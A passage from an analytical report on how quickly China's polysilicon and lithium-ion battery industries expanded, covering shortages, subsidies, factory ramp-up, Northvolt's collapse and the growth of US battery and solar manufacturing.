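### The shortage of 2020 to 2022

With so many foreign plants gone, the industry had fewer other sources of supply when Chinese plants failed. In 2020 an explosion shut down 8% of world polysilicon capacity, and flooding and technical faults shut three other plants. Together the closures cut that year's production by an estimated 4%, while solar installations grew by more than 20%. In 2021 Chinese regulators ordered some producers to cut output to save energy.

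The price of polysilicon rose from about $10 a kilogram in January 2021 to around $35 by the end of that year, and was still $35 in June 2022. Its share of module cost rose from 10% in early 2020 to almost 30%. Growth in solar installations slowed to 12% in 2021.

Chinese wafer makers kept expanding, adding almost 115 GW of capacity in 2021 even though wafer plants worldwide ran at only 50% of capacity.

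Module output then rose by about 37% in 2022, according to the IEA's 2023 briefing, while polysilicon was still expensive. Manufacturers had cut the silicon used per watt by an average of about 9% a year since 2010. Savings at that rate could have supported most of the growth in installations in 2021, but less than a quarter of the growth in output in 2022. Nearly all the rest had to come from new or expanded polysilicon plants.

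Supply responded faster than in the 2000s, probably because most of the new plants were in China. In its special report, the IEA expected nameplate capacity to rise from about 220 GW a year in 2021 to almost 400 GW by the end of 2022, although new plants would take time to reach full output. In October 2022 the IEA's solar programme still expected high prices to last for some time (pv magazine, *IEA PVPS expects polysilicon prices to stabilize by end of 2023*, 2022). But Chinese prices collapsed in the first half of 2023, about two and a half years after they began to climb.

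By then, far more capacity was on the way. In roughly the first quarter of 2023, companies announced another 570 GW a year of polysilicon capacity, according to the IEA. If they had built everything they had announced, polysilicon could have gone from the scarcest stage to the one with the largest surplus. Output could have been 96% more than the world would need in 2030 on the IEA's path to net-zero emissions, compared with 65% more for modules and 37% more for wafers.

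Companies built enough of the polysilicon plants they had announced to add to the glut after 2023, although they often announce plants they never build. VDMA's figure for polysilicon capacity at the end of 2025 is about three times the 400 GW a year that the IEA had expected for the end of 2022, which implies a doubling time of under two years. The two sources may count capacity differently, and part of the increase reflects lower silicon use per watt. Even so, polysilicon, the slowest stage to build, grew about as fast as the other stages once prices made expansion worthwhile.

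### Coal power and Xinjiang

China had less than 30% of the world's polysilicon capacity in 2010 and more than 75% in 2022, according to IEA figures in PV Tech's *Global solar PV manufacturing capacity could meet deployment needs in 2030*. In 2010, American, German, South Korean and Japanese producers had market shares similar to China's.

Cheap electricity helped Chinese firms pull ahead. Power accounts for over 40% of the cost of making polysilicon, and the IEA found that Chinese producers paid about $75 per MWh, almost 30% below the world average for industry. At 50 kWh per kilogram, their electricity cost $3.75 per kilogram, about $1.50 less than at the average price. That saving was roughly a sixth of their total production cost, which was at most about $9.40 per kilogram. A saving of that size could determine which firms survived when polysilicon sold for $10, but it mattered much less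 at $35. Cheap power therefore probably helped China more during the long surplus than during the shortages, when building quickly mattered more. Chinese duties on American, European and South Korean polysilicon also protected domestic producers from 2014.

Much of this industry was built in Xinjiang, a region in China's far west where coal often supplies more than 75% of the power and the government offers favourable electricity rates. Xinjiang had 42% of world polysilicon capacity in 2021, and one plant there had 14%.

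In Xinjiang, the Chinese government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, and moved others into jobs through state labour programmes. In May 2021, researchers at Sheffield Hallam University reported that every polysilicon producer in the region had either taken part in such programmes or bought from suppliers that had. The researchers argued that workers could not freely refuse the jobs. The Chinese government denies that it uses forced labour.

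The following month, US customs officials began to block imports containing silicon from Hoshine, a Xinjiang company that makes the crude silicon used in polysilicon plants. The US Energy Department estimated that the block reduced American panel imports by 7 GW, the IEA reports. Manufacturers sent 2.5 GW of those panels to other countries and never made the other 4.5 GW. Since June 2022, under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, customs officials have presumed that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involves forced labour unless the importer can prove otherwise.

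IEA PVPS expected the new law to increase American polysilicon production, and pv magazine reported that REC Silicon planned to restart an idle plant at Moses Lake, in Washington state. The company restarted it, but even with the buildings and reactors already in place, it could not reliably make silicon pure enough. It stopped making polysilicon there at the end of 2024 after its product failed a customer's purity tests. In China, producers planned most of their new plants outside Xinjiang, which reduced the region's share but left the rest of the world just as dependent on China.

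### Whether a slow stage lowers long-run growth

In both shortages, solar growth slowed for a year or two and then sped up again. The industry's two fastest periods of growth, 2007 to 2011 and 2019 to 2023, both included years when polysilicon plants ordered during a shortage were opening.

Long lead times also help explain why producers built too much capacity. Suppose demand for polysilicon is doubling every three years, or growing 26% a year. Producers whose plants take two years to build should plan for demand 59% above today's. If demand grows by only 15% a year, it will be 32% higher when the plants open, and the industry will have a fifth more capacity than it needs. With a lead time of six months, the same mistake would leave a surplus of about 5%. Rivals also responded to the same high price at once, as they did in the rest of the chain. Yearly investment in solar factories has ranged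 from less than $1 billion to $15 billion, even though solar installations have risen every year since 2006.

Nobody can observe how fast solar would have grown with plentiful polysilicon, and some projects that developers cancelled when prices were high may never have returned. But a pause of a year or two has little effect on average growth over a long period. If an industry that normally doubles every 2.6 years stopped growing for two years out of fifteen, its average doubling time would lengthen only to 3.0 years. With the same pause in a four-year period, it would lengthen to 5.2 years. The slowest stage therefore matters much more to a forecast of how quickly production could respond to a demand shock than to a forecast covering fifteen years.

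A stage that is slow to build would lower long-run growth if its capacity could not keep doubling. Polysilicon capacity could keep doubling because quartz is abundant and Chinese firms knew how to build the plants. The supply of silver, which carries the current out of most solar cells, may be harder to expand. Solar manufacturers used 11% of the world's silver production in 2021, and the average mine that opened in the 2010s took 17 years from discovery to first production. Panel makers have so far coped by using less silver in each cell and buying a larger share of the world's supply, but that share cannot keep doubling for long.

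## Lithium-ion battery cells in China, 2010 to 2026

Chinese factories made a few gigawatt-hours (GWh) of lithium-ion cells in 2010 and about 1,900 GWh in 2025. Output grew in bursts, as solar output did, and doubled every 1.7 to 1.9 years on average, compared with 2.6 years for Chinese solar modules.

| Year | Chinese cell capacity (GWh a year) | Chinese output, all lithium-ion cells (GWh) | Vehicle cells only (GWh) | Doubling time of all-cell output since the row above (years) |
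|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | – | 4–8 | under 1 | – |
| 2015 | – | 47 | 17 | 1.4–2.0 |
| 2020 | 345–477 | 157 | 83 | 2.9 |
| 2022 | – | 750 | 466 | 0.9 |
| 2024 | about 2,600 | 1,170 | 791 | 3.1 |
| 2025 | over 3,200 | about 1,890 | 1,201 | 1.4 |

No single source covers the whole period. The 2010 range assumes that China made between a fifth and a third of the 20 to 25 GWh sold worldwide. Output for 2015 comes from GGII, a Chinese battery research firm, and output for 2020 to 2024 from China's industry ministry. The last figure is China's 86% share of the 2,200 GWh made worldwide in 2025, both from Benchmark's *The top five battery producers*. The vehicle column shows output up to 2020 and sales from 2022. Its last two rows come from CABIA's *2026年3月动力电池月度信息* (2026), the monthly report of China's car-battery industry alliance.

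The lower capacity figure for 2020 comes from Wood Mackenzie's *Global lithium-ion cell manufacturing capacity to quadruple to 1.3 TWh by 2030*. The higher one is based on Benchmark's estimate that China had 65% of the world's capacity of 734 GWh a year. The later capacity figures are based on the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), which reports world capacity of more than 4,000 GWh a year at the end of 2025, over 80% of it in China.

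China's cell production capacity grew at least as fast as the common claim of two to three years per doubling. The doubling time was probably a little under two years. If capacity had doubled every three years, China would have had at least 100 GWh a year in 2010, several times what the whole world then made. A two-year doubling time implies about 18 GWh a year in 2010, which is still probably too high, because China made at most 8 GWh that year. In about 2020, Wood Mackenzie projected that China would have just over 800 GWh a year of capacity by 2030, but China had four times that by the end of 2025.

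### Checking two much-quoted growth figures

Benchmark reports that capacity grew sixfold between 2020 and 2025, which implies a doubling time of 1.9 years, or 1.8 years using its unrounded numbers. Figures from a Chinese official imply a doubling time of 1.1 years for output of "power batteries", the kind that drive vehicles. Yao Zhenzhi, of a centre under the industry ministry, said that this output rose from 83.4 GWh in 2020 to over 1,000 GWh in 2024, according to Li (2025), in *China's Share of Global Power Battery Market Exceeds 60%*.

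The official figure seems to compare two different things. CABIA's 2024 total of 1,096.8 GWh includes cells for grid storage, and vehicle cells made up only 76% of sales that year. If their share of output was the same, factories produced about 835 GWh of vehicle cells.

| Quantity | Start | End | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capacity, all cells | 734 GWh a year (2020) | 4,800 GWh a year (2025) | 1.8 |
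| World shipments, all cells | 263 GWh (2020) | 1,945 GWh (2025) | 1.7 |
| Chinese output, all cells | 157 GWh (2020) | about 1,890 GWh (2025) | 1.4 |
| Chinese vehicle cells, storage removed | 83 GWh (2020) | about 835 GWh (2024) | 1.2 |
| The same, starting a year earlier | 85 GWh (2019) | about 835 GWh (2024) | 1.5 |

Removing the storage cells lengthens the doubling time only from 1.1 to 1.2 years. The starting year affects the doubling time more. Vehicle-cell output fell slightly in 2020, after the government cut subsidies for electric cars and the pandemic closed factories, so growth measured from that year includes a rebound.

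Benchmark's figure covers the whole world, all lithium-ion cells, and capacity instead of output. Using capacity instead of output matters least, because world shipments, reported in a draft prospectus filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange, grew only slightly faster than world capacity. Most of the gap arises because China grew faster than other countries, and vehicle cells grew faster than phone and laptop cells. Vehicle cells also started from a small base in an industry that already had trained engineers, material suppliers and machines for making phone batteries. The all-cell figures are therefore a better guide to how fast an industry can build factories.

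### Inside a cell factory

A cell factory is harder to run well than a module factory because small faults early in the process can ruin the finished product. The slurry for each electrode contains a binder that glues the powders together, and the coated foil dries in an oven up to 100 metres long.

The drying oven usually limits the speed of the line. If the slurry dries too fast, the escaping liquid carries the binder to the surface, and the coating cracks or peels off the foil, so running the foil faster requires a longer oven. The coating's weight must also be even to within a percent or two. Where the negative electrode is too thin to absorb all the lithium from the positive one, lithium metal builds up and can eventually pierce the separator and short-circuit the cell.

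Blades then cut the dried and pressed foil into strips without leaving burrs or metal dust. From this step until the cell is sealed, the factory has to keep the air extremely dry, because moisture reacts with the electrolyte salt to form acid. Machines wind or stack the electrodes, aligning them to within a millimetre, then weld on the contacts and fill the case with electrolyte under vacuum. The electrolyte takes hours to soak into the pores.

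Next, the factory slowly charges the cells for the first time, a step called formation. Some of the electrolyte breaks down on the negative electrode and leaves a thin solid layer, which lets lithium ions through but prevents further breakdown. If the current is too high, the layer forms unevenly and the cell wears out early. Formation can take from several hours to more than a day. The factory then ages the cells by storing them for one to three weeks, and measures their voltage before and after. A cell that loses charge too quickly probably has a tiny internal short circuit.

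A factory that makes 20 GWh of cells a year, at half a kilowatt-hour each, finishes about 110,000 cells a day. If formation takes a day, it needs 110,000 charging positions, and if ageing takes two weeks, it must store about 1.5 million cells. The factory can buy more chargers and racks, so these steps raise its cost more than they limit its speed. The delay in finding faults is a bigger problem, because if a coating machine goes slightly wrong and the fault appears only during ageing, the factory may have made more than a million suspect cells before anyone notices.

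Yield, the share of cells good enough to sell, also falls with every step. In a ten-step process, about 90% of cells pass every step if each step passes 99% of them, but only 74% do if each passes 97%. The IEA estimates that a producer needs an average yield above 90% to compete today. A factory with a 70% yield buys almost 30% more material for each good cell than one with a 90% yield, and materials account for most of a cell's cost.

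### From groundbreaking to full output

Chinese firms can build a battery cell factory almost as quickly as a solar factory. The battery maker CALB and the carmaker Leapmotor broke ground on a joint plant on 28 November 2025 and planned to start production in June 2026, about seven months later, according to Gasgoo's *Overview of new power battery investment and construction projects in Q4 2025*. The June date was a target, and the plant would still have to raise its yield after opening.

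The IEA finds that most cell factories can take more than five years after opening to approach their nominal output. New firms usually need longer than established ones. Experienced firms also take longer in countries with few specialised workers and no equipment makers nearby to fix problems. Northvolt and other plants outside China have faced this difficulty.

When an industry is growing fast, a slow ramp-up makes nameplate capacity a poor guide to output. If world capacity grew at Benchmark's rate for 2020 to 2025 and each plant took five years to climb steadily to full output, most plants would be new, and the industry could use only about 45% of its nameplate capacity even with unlimited orders. It could use 70% with a two-year climb and 83% with a one-year climb. Benchmark's figures for 2025 imply an actual utilisation of 46%.

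The close match with the five-year case is partly a coincidence, because established Chinese firms ramp up faster than that case assumes and many producers were short of orders for part of the period. But some of the apparent overcapacity in batteries is new plants that cannot yet produce as much as their owners claim. Benchmark's figures for CATL, the largest producer, fit this explanation. In 2025 CATL made over a quarter of the world's cells with 17% of the world's capacity, so its plants ran at two-thirds of nameplate capacity or more, while other producers' plants averaged about 41% at most. CATL also had more orders than most of its rivals, so these figures don't show how much of the difference came from skill and how much from demand.

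### Subsidies and the approved-supplier list

China's government created much of the early demand for vehicle cells. The IEA's *The rise of lithium-ion batteries* (2026) traces the policy to the early 2000s, when officials saw electric vehicles as a way to enter a car industry that foreign companies dominated, and to import less oil. The government paid for electric buses at the 2008 Beijing Olympics. In 2009 it began the "Ten Cities, Thousand Vehicles" programme, which put electric vehicles into public fleets and gave battery makers their first reliable orders.

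Subsidies for private buyers followed in 2013, and an exemption from purchase tax in 2014. The central government paid up to 60,000 yuan (about $10,000) per car, and many cities added their own subsidies. Some large cities that rationed licence plates for petrol cars made plates for electric cars much easier to get. Annual sales of electric vehicles rose from less than 20,000 in 2013 to over 300,000 in 2016, doubling about every nine months.

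Subsidies attracted new battery makers, whose number in China tripled between 2013 and 2015 and peaked at 217 in 2016. The subsidies also attracted fraud, and in 2016 the finance ministry found that five companies had claimed about 1 billion yuan for vehicles they had not finished or had not fitted with batteries.

From 2015 to 2019, buyers of electric vehicles could get a subsidy only if the battery came from an approved supplier, and all the approved suppliers were Chinese. The South Korean firms LG Chem and Samsung SDI had just opened car-battery plants in Nanjing and Xi'an, and the rule effectively shut them out of the market those plants were built to serve. In late 2016 the industry ministry also proposed raising the minimum capacity for vehicle-battery makers to 8 GWh a year, forty times the previous level. Only the largest few had that much. The proposal never took effect, but it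 gave the others a reason to build quickly.

The approved-supplier list probably affected who owned China's battery factories more than how many were built. Without it, LG and Samsung would have supplied some of the same cars, partly from plants in China. Wood Mackenzie reports that both companies added lines there once their batteries qualified for subsidies. But the list gave domestic firms several years of orders while they improved their yields, and yields matter more in batteries than in solar modules. Local governments also offered battery firms cheap land and state-backed capital, as they had to solar firms.

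The IEA suggests that creating the world's largest market for electric vehicles may have been the government's most important measure, because firms could expand to meet existing orders. That is plausible, since vehicle-cell output stopped growing when the government cut subsidies in 2019, but it is hard to test because China used nearly every other kind of support at the same time. From 2018, the government also set minimum targets for carmakers' production of electric vehicles, so demand did not depend entirely on the subsidies, which ended in 2022.

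### CATL, BYD and their machine builders

Two firms gained most from these policies. Zeng Yuqun founded CATL in 2011 in the coastal city of Ningde, with a team from ATL, which made phone batteries. CATL's engineers learned what a carmaker would accept by working through a very detailed specification from an early customer, BMW's joint venture in China. CATL sold about 2 GWh of cells in 2015 and 21 GWh in 2018, so its sales more than doubled each year on average.

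BYD also began with phone batteries. Its founder, Wang Chuanfu, could not afford the automated production lines his Japanese competitors used in the 1990s, so he divided the work into simple tasks that people could do by hand. BYD bought a small carmaker in 2003 and still makes both cars and cells. Its car business gives its battery plants steady orders, an advantage few other cell producers have.

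In 2020, LG's battery business had more capacity than either CATL or BYD, according to Benchmark. By 2025 it had dropped to third place and was the only non-Chinese company in the top five. Many smaller Chinese producers have left the vehicle market, a consolidation with no comparable equivalent in solar. CABIA counted 36 firms that supplied batteries for vehicles made in China in the first quarter of 2026, ten fewer than a year earlier. CATL and BYD together supplied almost 65% of those batteries.

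The first large Chinese plants relied on Japanese and South Korean machines, especially for coating. Chinese toolmakers such as Wuxi Lead Intelligent then learned to build winding machines and charging equipment, and eventually whole production lines. They grew alongside their customers, which helps explain how factories could open so quickly after 2020. Their profits depend heavily on how much cell makers are building. Wuxi Lead's profit rose 447% in 2025, to 1.56 billion yuan, according to Huanqiu.

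In October 2025 the Chinese government announced export controls that would have covered battery-making machines and technology as well as battery materials. It then suspended them for a year.

### Cheaper chemistry and the lithium price spike

Carmakers use two main types of positive electrode. One contains nickel, usually with cobalt and manganese, and stores more energy per kilogram. The other, lithium iron phosphate (LFP), is cheaper and less likely to catch fire, and contains neither nickel nor cobalt. Most early Chinese electric buses used LFP. From 2017 the government paid higher subsidies for batteries that stored more energy per kilogram, and carmakers moved towards nickel. By 2019 LFP had only about a third of the Chinese vehicle market.

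LFP recovered as the subsidies shrank. CATL and BYD also found ways to fit large flat cells directly into a battery pack without grouping them into modules, which saved space and weight and partly offset the chemistry's disadvantage. In the first quarter of 2026, LFP accounted for 82% of Chinese vehicle and storage cell output, according to CABIA. The IEA puts LFP's share of the world's electric-vehicle batteries at over 55% in 2025, when LFP packs cost over 40% less per kilowatt-hour than nickel-based ones.

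The switch let cell makers keep expanding without a matching increase in nickel and cobalt mining. But they still needed lithium, and lithium mines take years to open. Mining companies had cut investment when prices were low in 2019 and 2020, just before cell output rose sharply.

The price of lithium carbonate in China rose from about 50,000 yuan a tonne at the start of 2021 to almost 600,000 yuan in November 2022. An LFP cell needs roughly 0.6 kg of it per kilowatt-hour, so at spot prices the lithium carbonate for one kilowatt-hour of cells rose in price from about 30 yuan to 360 yuan, an increase of nearly $50. Many firms paid less under long-term contracts. BloombergNEF found that the average battery pack cost about 7% more in 2022 than in 2021, the first rise since its survey began in 2010.

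Chinese cell output nonetheless more than doubled in 2022. Car buyers in China had a reason not to wait for lower prices, because subsidies were about to end. The polysilicon shortage, by contrast, had slowed growth in solar installations because the owner of a planned solar farm can wait a year for cheaper panels. After the car subsidies ended, cell makers had too much stock, just as new lithium mines were opening in Australia, Africa and China. The price of lithium fell by more than 85% from its peak, according to IEA figures in Energize's *Global battery demand surpasses 1 TWh for first time*.

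Lithium prices rose again in 2025, partly because demand for grid storage grew faster than producers had expected and partly because CATL suspended work at its Jianxiawo mine. At the start of 2026, lithium cost more than twice as much as a year earlier, but still about 70% less than at its 2022 peak.

### Why cells became cheaper

*Determinants of Lithium-Ion Battery Technology Cost Decline* (2021), by Micah Ziegler, Juhyun Song and Jessika Trancik, gives the most detailed explanation of falling cell costs, but it covers the late 1990s to the early 2010s, before China dominated the industry. It breaks down the change in costs using much the same method as Kavlak and colleagues' study of solar modules.

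About 38% of the cost decline came from storing more charge in each cell, which lets the same case, foil and factory time produce more watt-hours. Cheaper materials for the positive electrode contributed another 18%. Ziegler and colleagues linked these changes to broader causes, attributing 54% of the decline to public and private research and development, mostly in chemistry and materials science, and about 30% to economies of scale.

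These results suggest that a battery maker in that period would have gained much less by building more copies of an existing plant. They also mean some of the growth in GWh came from better cells rather than more machines, just as solar cells became thinner and more efficient. As in the solar study, the share credited to research depends partly on judgement.

In the years the study covers, Japanese and South Korean firms made most cells, largely for phones and laptops. The share due to scale may well have risen since, as Chinese plants grew from hundreds of megawatt-hours a year to tens of gigawatt-hours. According to the IEA, cell prices fell by around 80% between 2000 and 2010 and by 97% between 2000 and 2025, which implies a fall of about 85% since 2010. If cumulative production grew roughly in line with yearly demand, which rose somewhat less than a hundredfold, the learning rate after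 2010 was about 25%, close to solar's.

Recent prices make this rate look a little better than it is. The IEA notes that many suppliers of cathode materials have lost money since 2023, and that their losses help keep batteries cheap. These materials account for 25–30% of the cost of an LFP cell, so cell prices could rise if the surviving suppliers raised their prices enough to make a profit.

### Too many factories, then too few storage cells

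The factories that firms ordered during the boom of 2021 and 2022 opened as growth slowed. Chinese cell output rose by about 25% a year in 2023 and 2024, after more than doubling in each of the two years before. In 2024 the world had more than three times as much battery cell manufacturing capacity as it needed, compared with about twice as much for solar, according to the IEA's *The market value of key energy technologies reached record levels in 2025*. Chinese plants ran at roughly 45% of nameplate capacity.

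Cell makers responded with a price war, as solar firms had done. SMM's *Analysis of Production and Sales of Selected Listed Lithium Battery Enterprises* (2026) found that cell prices were near record lows in 2025 and that smaller firms tried to make up for thin margins by selling much more. But CATL, the strongest producer, had an operating margin of 10–15% every year from 2020 to 2024 and 18% in 2025, while nearly every large solar manufacturer was losing money. Carmakers test a cell for a long time before using it and risk expensive recalls if it fails, so they are probably less willing than panel buyers to switch to the cheapest supplier.

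Grid storage batteries, which charge when electricity is plentiful and discharge when demand is high, then made up for much of the weaker demand elsewhere. According to CABIA, Chinese firms sold about 113 GWh of storage cells in 2023, 248 GWh in 2024 and 500 GWh in 2025. Storage accounted for 38% of the growth in vehicle and storage cell sales in 2025, and for just over half in the first quarter of 2026.

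Huanqiu reports that by the second half of 2025 buyers were struggling to get any storage cells, even though the industry still had a large surplus of capacity. Storage projects mostly need large LFP cells in a few standard sizes, which many older lines cannot make without a refit. As in the solar supply chain, a particular product can be scarce even when total capacity is in surplus.

Estimates of the size of the storage cell market differ. For the first quarter of 2026, CABIA puts sales at 145 GWh, while GGII puts shipments at 215 GWh, according to gmt8press' *In the first quarter of 2026, China's lithium battery shipments reached 525GWh*. Both figures more than doubled in a year.

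Sales may also exceed use. In the same quarter, Chinese firms sold 292 GWh of vehicle cells, but only 125 GWh went into vehicles made in China. That was 4% less than a year earlier, after the government halved the purchase-tax exemption. Firms exported another 57 GWh. The remaining 110 GWh went into inventory or into uses that CABIA doesn't count as vehicle installations.

### The new building plans

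Cell makers began announcing factories again in 2025. That year they planned 64 new cell projects totaling more than 1,100 GWh a year, about twice the capacity planned in 2024, according to an industry count in Seetao. GGII counted plans by 19 producers in early 2026 for about 900 GWh a year, at a cost of 180 billion yuan ($26.3 billion), as reported in South China Morning Post's *China amps up battery buildout to '10 times US 2025 capacity'*. About 70% of that capacity is for storage. Firms announced this storage capacity, over 600 GWh a year, in two months, according to 1001rss' *China throws the switch on battery buildout*.

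These totals are large, but they do not imply unusually fast growth because the industry is already so big. Together they come to about 2,000 GWh a year, roughly 60% of China's capacity at the end of 2025. If firms built all of it within two years and closed nothing, capacity would be doubling about every three years, more slowly than it did between 2020 and 2025. Firms rarely build everything they announce. IEA's *Recent trends* finds that companies worldwide have recently completed or cancelled more capacity than they have newly announced.

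Firm orders support some of the expansion. EVE Energy, a Chinese producer that specialises in storage, shipped 44 GWh of storage cells in the first half of 2026 and had more orders than it could fill, according to SMM's *800 GWh Is Just the Beginning*. S&P Global's *Eve Energy plans 11 billion yuan investment in new battery capacity* reports that in April the company announced two projects with a combined 110 GWh a year, which brought its plans for the year to 230 GWh. CATL has told suppliers that it aims to make 1,300 GWh of cells in 2026, 30% more than its previous target, according to Benchmark's *CATL revises 2026 production guidance up 30% to 1,300GWh*. The new target is more than all of China made in 2024.

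Other firms with less to offer are following the market leaders. *中国储能行业的危与机* (February 2026), from S&P's Chinese ratings arm, 标普信用评级（中国）, described a storage industry with both strong demand and structural overcapacity. Makers of vehicle batteries and solar inverters can enter it easily because the technology is similar, and those that entered kept competing on price. The ratings firm expected rising lithium costs to support prices for better products, but not for the basic ones that too many factories can make.

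GGII forecast that Chinese shipments of all lithium-ion cells would grow by nearly 30% in 2026, to over 2,300 GWh, according to iTiger. At that rate, shipments would double in 2.6 years. First-quarter shipments were 67% higher than a year earlier, so the forecast may prove too low unless growth slows sharply.

China's half-year energy storage installations, however, fell for the first time in the first half of 2026, to 59 GWh, while overseas orders rose by 83%, according to Xiao (2026), in *China's half-year energy storage deployments post first-ever decline to 22GW/59GWh*. The new factories therefore depend increasingly on foreign customers, whose governments can impose tariffs.

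Beijing has intervened earlier in batteries than it did in solar. In September 2026 it reportedly stopped approving new storage-cell plants, though firms could finish plants they had already started (Benchmark, *India's battery supply growth needs to accelerate to catch up with demand*). It has also ended an eleven-year-old tax exemption for battery makers. Even so, Yu reported in October that storage capacity was still growing by record amounts (*China's 420GWh storage boom enters a quality reset*, 2026).

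## The same factories outside China

Battery and panel makers in Europe, the United States and India have bought much of the same equipment as Chinese firms, often from the same toolmakers. Some of these industries grew faster than China's, while one of the best-funded factories produced almost nothing. Comparing them helps separate four possible causes of China's growth: money, protected demand, experienced engineers and nearby suppliers.

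### Northvolt

Northvolt, a Swedish company founded in 2017 by two former Tesla executives, had plenty of money and customers. It had raised over $15 billion by the time it filed for US bankruptcy protection in November 2024, according to Chemistry World's *Northvolt bankruptcy dents European battery industry ambitions*. *Europe's great battery hope Northvolt fights for survival*, a Financial Times article reposted by World Energy Data, lists $4.5 billion of equity and $9.3 billion of debt, plus $3.8 billion of government support for later plants in Germany and Canada. Carmakers and industrial firms had placed orders worth more than $50 billion, and many had bought shares in the company.

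Its first factory, in the northern Swedish town of Skellefteå, had a nameplate capacity of 16 GWh a year. In 2023 it made less than 1% of that, according to Financial Times figures quoted by Bits&Chips. Peter Carlsson, then the chief executive, said in 2024 that the factory would make about 1 GWh that year if it managed to increase production fivefold, Global Construction Review reports. He expected "a handful" of gigawatt-hours in 2025, but Fortune (2025) gives a company target of just over 1 GWh for that year. The factory never got beyond 1 GWh, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What does Northvolt's bankruptcy mean for Europe's battery ambitions?*

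Many of the machines came from a company that also equips Chinese factories. KrASIA's *Northvolt's fall* reports that an equipment supplier from the Chinese city of Wuxi sent hundreds of workers to Europe. Financial Times reporting reposted by World Energy Data identifies Wuxi Lead as a large employer of the Chinese workers at Skellefteå, who stayed longer than planned. A former engineer recalled that when he and his colleagues did not hear an alarm, a Wuxi worker used Google Translate to tell them to leave. Carlsson blamed the delays partly on difficult relations with Chinese and Korean equipment makers, which had never had a Western customer. He also blamed the pandemic and the difficulty of managing a workforce of many nationalities.

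In its bankruptcy announcement, Northvolt (2025) reported that output had doubled and yield had improved by 50% since September 2024. Yield cannot exceed 100%, so if it rose by half, it was at most 67% in September and probably much lower, compared with the 90% needed to compete. Northvolt also said it had delivered its first million cells to a European customer. If each cell held about half a kilowatt-hour, a factory running at 16 GWh a year would have made that many in less than two weeks.

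Northvolt planned to make its Skellefteå factory almost four times as large while the factory was still producing less than 1% of its capacity. It was also preparing plants in Gothenburg, Germany and Canada, and aimed for 150 GWh a year by 2030. It also tried to make its own cathode material, the powder for the positive electrode, but gave up in 2024. Carlsson later said he should have slowed some of the expansion earlier. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2025* (2025) similarly attributes the company's problems to having too little experience and taking on too much to concentrate on making good cells.

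BMW cancelled an order worth €2 billion in June 2024 because of the delays, and gave it to Samsung SDI. That September Northvolt announced 1,600 job cuts, a quarter of its staff, and suspended the expansion at Skellefteå. The parent company and four of its Swedish subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy in Sweden on 12 March 2025. In its announcement, Northvolt also blamed rising capital costs and changes in demand. Those probably hurt the company, but BMW still wanted the cells and bought them from a more experienced producer.

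Lyten, a Californian battery company, completed its purchase of the Swedish plants in February 2026 and promised to restart Skellefteå immediately and sell cells in the second half of the year (Lyten, 2026). By the end of October the factory had about 300 employees, most of them from Northvolt, and Lyten expected to deliver the first cells in early 2027, according to Evertiq's *Lyten söker partner för katodtillverkning i Skellefteå* (2026). The restart would therefore take about a year, even though the buildings and machines were already there. Lyten may be moving slowly to save money, so technical problems may not explain the whole delay. It still imports cathode material from China and South Korea, and is looking for an experienced partner to make it on site.

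Northvolt's planned factory near Heide, Germany, would have employed 3,000 people. Lyten wants to start with a much smaller one, but it missed its target of signing a contract by the end of September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *SPD fordert mehr Einsatz für Pläne des US-Batterieherstellers Lyten* (2026). The IEA reports that Germany has assumed over €600 million of the project's debt. Norway's Morrow Batteries has also gone bankrupt. In August Lyten was close to buying Morrow's assets, according to Staunstrup's *Lyten fortsätter shoppingrundan, nu i Norge* (2026).

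### American battery plants

The US Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 offered manufacturers a tax credit of $35 per kilowatt-hour of battery cells made in the country. It also gave buyers of qualifying electric cars up to $7,500. American cell capacity doubled in two years, to more than 200 GWh a year in 2024. It grew by about another 50% in 2025, a pace that would double it in 1.7 years. The IEA puts China's growth in 2025 at just over 25%, a doubling time of about three years. But China started from a much larger base and added more than three times as much capacity that year as the United States and the European Union combined.

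Korean companies accounted for nearly 70% of the American growth in 2024. Companies based in North America owned over 35% of US capacity in 2025, not counting joint ventures with Asian producers, and most of that was Tesla's. These companies made only about 3% of the batteries in electric vehicles sold that year. Tesla began large-scale cell production only in 2023 and still buys most of its cells from Panasonic, LG and CATL.

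Tesla could claim the same subsidy in the same country as the Asian firms, and its own car business was a guaranteed customer. The comparison isn't entirely fair because Panasonic started years earlier, and nameplate figures for new plants are often optimistic. Still, the gap is so large that experience probably explains much of it.

Even with its experience, LG needed tax credits to make American production profitable. Its battery business reported an operating profit of more than $400 million in 2024, but the IEA calculates that it would have lost about $650 million without the tax credits. The credits were worth over $1 billion to LG that year.

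In July 2025 Congress voted to end the credit for car buyers from October and tighten the rules on Chinese suppliers, but it kept the credit for battery makers. Companies cancelled 19 American factory projects in the electric-vehicle supply chain that year, worth $22 billion, according to Clean Investment Monitor's *Tracking Global Clean Technology Investment*. They also announced $21 billion of new ones. Capacity still grew because plants planned in earlier years were opening.

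Grid storage made up for some of the loss. Nine American projects, with nearly a quarter of the country's operating capacity, have switched at least some lines from car batteries to storage. Storage accounted for 97% of the battery factory investment announced in 2025. A factory that can serve two markets is less likely to become worthless when a government changes its policy on one of them.

Ford owns its new battery plant in Marshall, Michigan, but draws on Chinese experience to run it. Ford licenses technology from CATL, whose engineers helped set up thousands of machines and are helping to train the workers, according to Kothari in *Ford Fathom's LFP Batteries Begin Production In Michigan*. Production started in October 2026. RTTNews' *Ford Starts U.S. Battery Production With CATL Technology* (2026) reports that the first cells are for prototypes and that Ford plans to raise output in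 2027. Ford has halved the plant's planned capacity from 40 to 20 GWh a year because it now expects to make fewer electric cars.

### American panels without American cells

The 2022 law also paid solar manufacturers 7 cents for each watt of modules they assembled in the United States, and another 4 cents if they made the cells. By late 2025 a complete Chinese module cost about 9 cents a watt. Tariffs kept most of those modules out, so a company could profit by importing cells and assembling them into modules in the United States.

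The table uses counts by the Solar Energy Industries Association, the American trade body, and Wood Mackenzie.

| Date | US module capacity (GW a year) | US cell capacity (GW a year) | US wafer capacity (GW a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | about 8 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2023 | 14.5 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | 42.1 | about 1 | 0 |
| Autumn 2025 | about 60 | about 3 | first plant starting |

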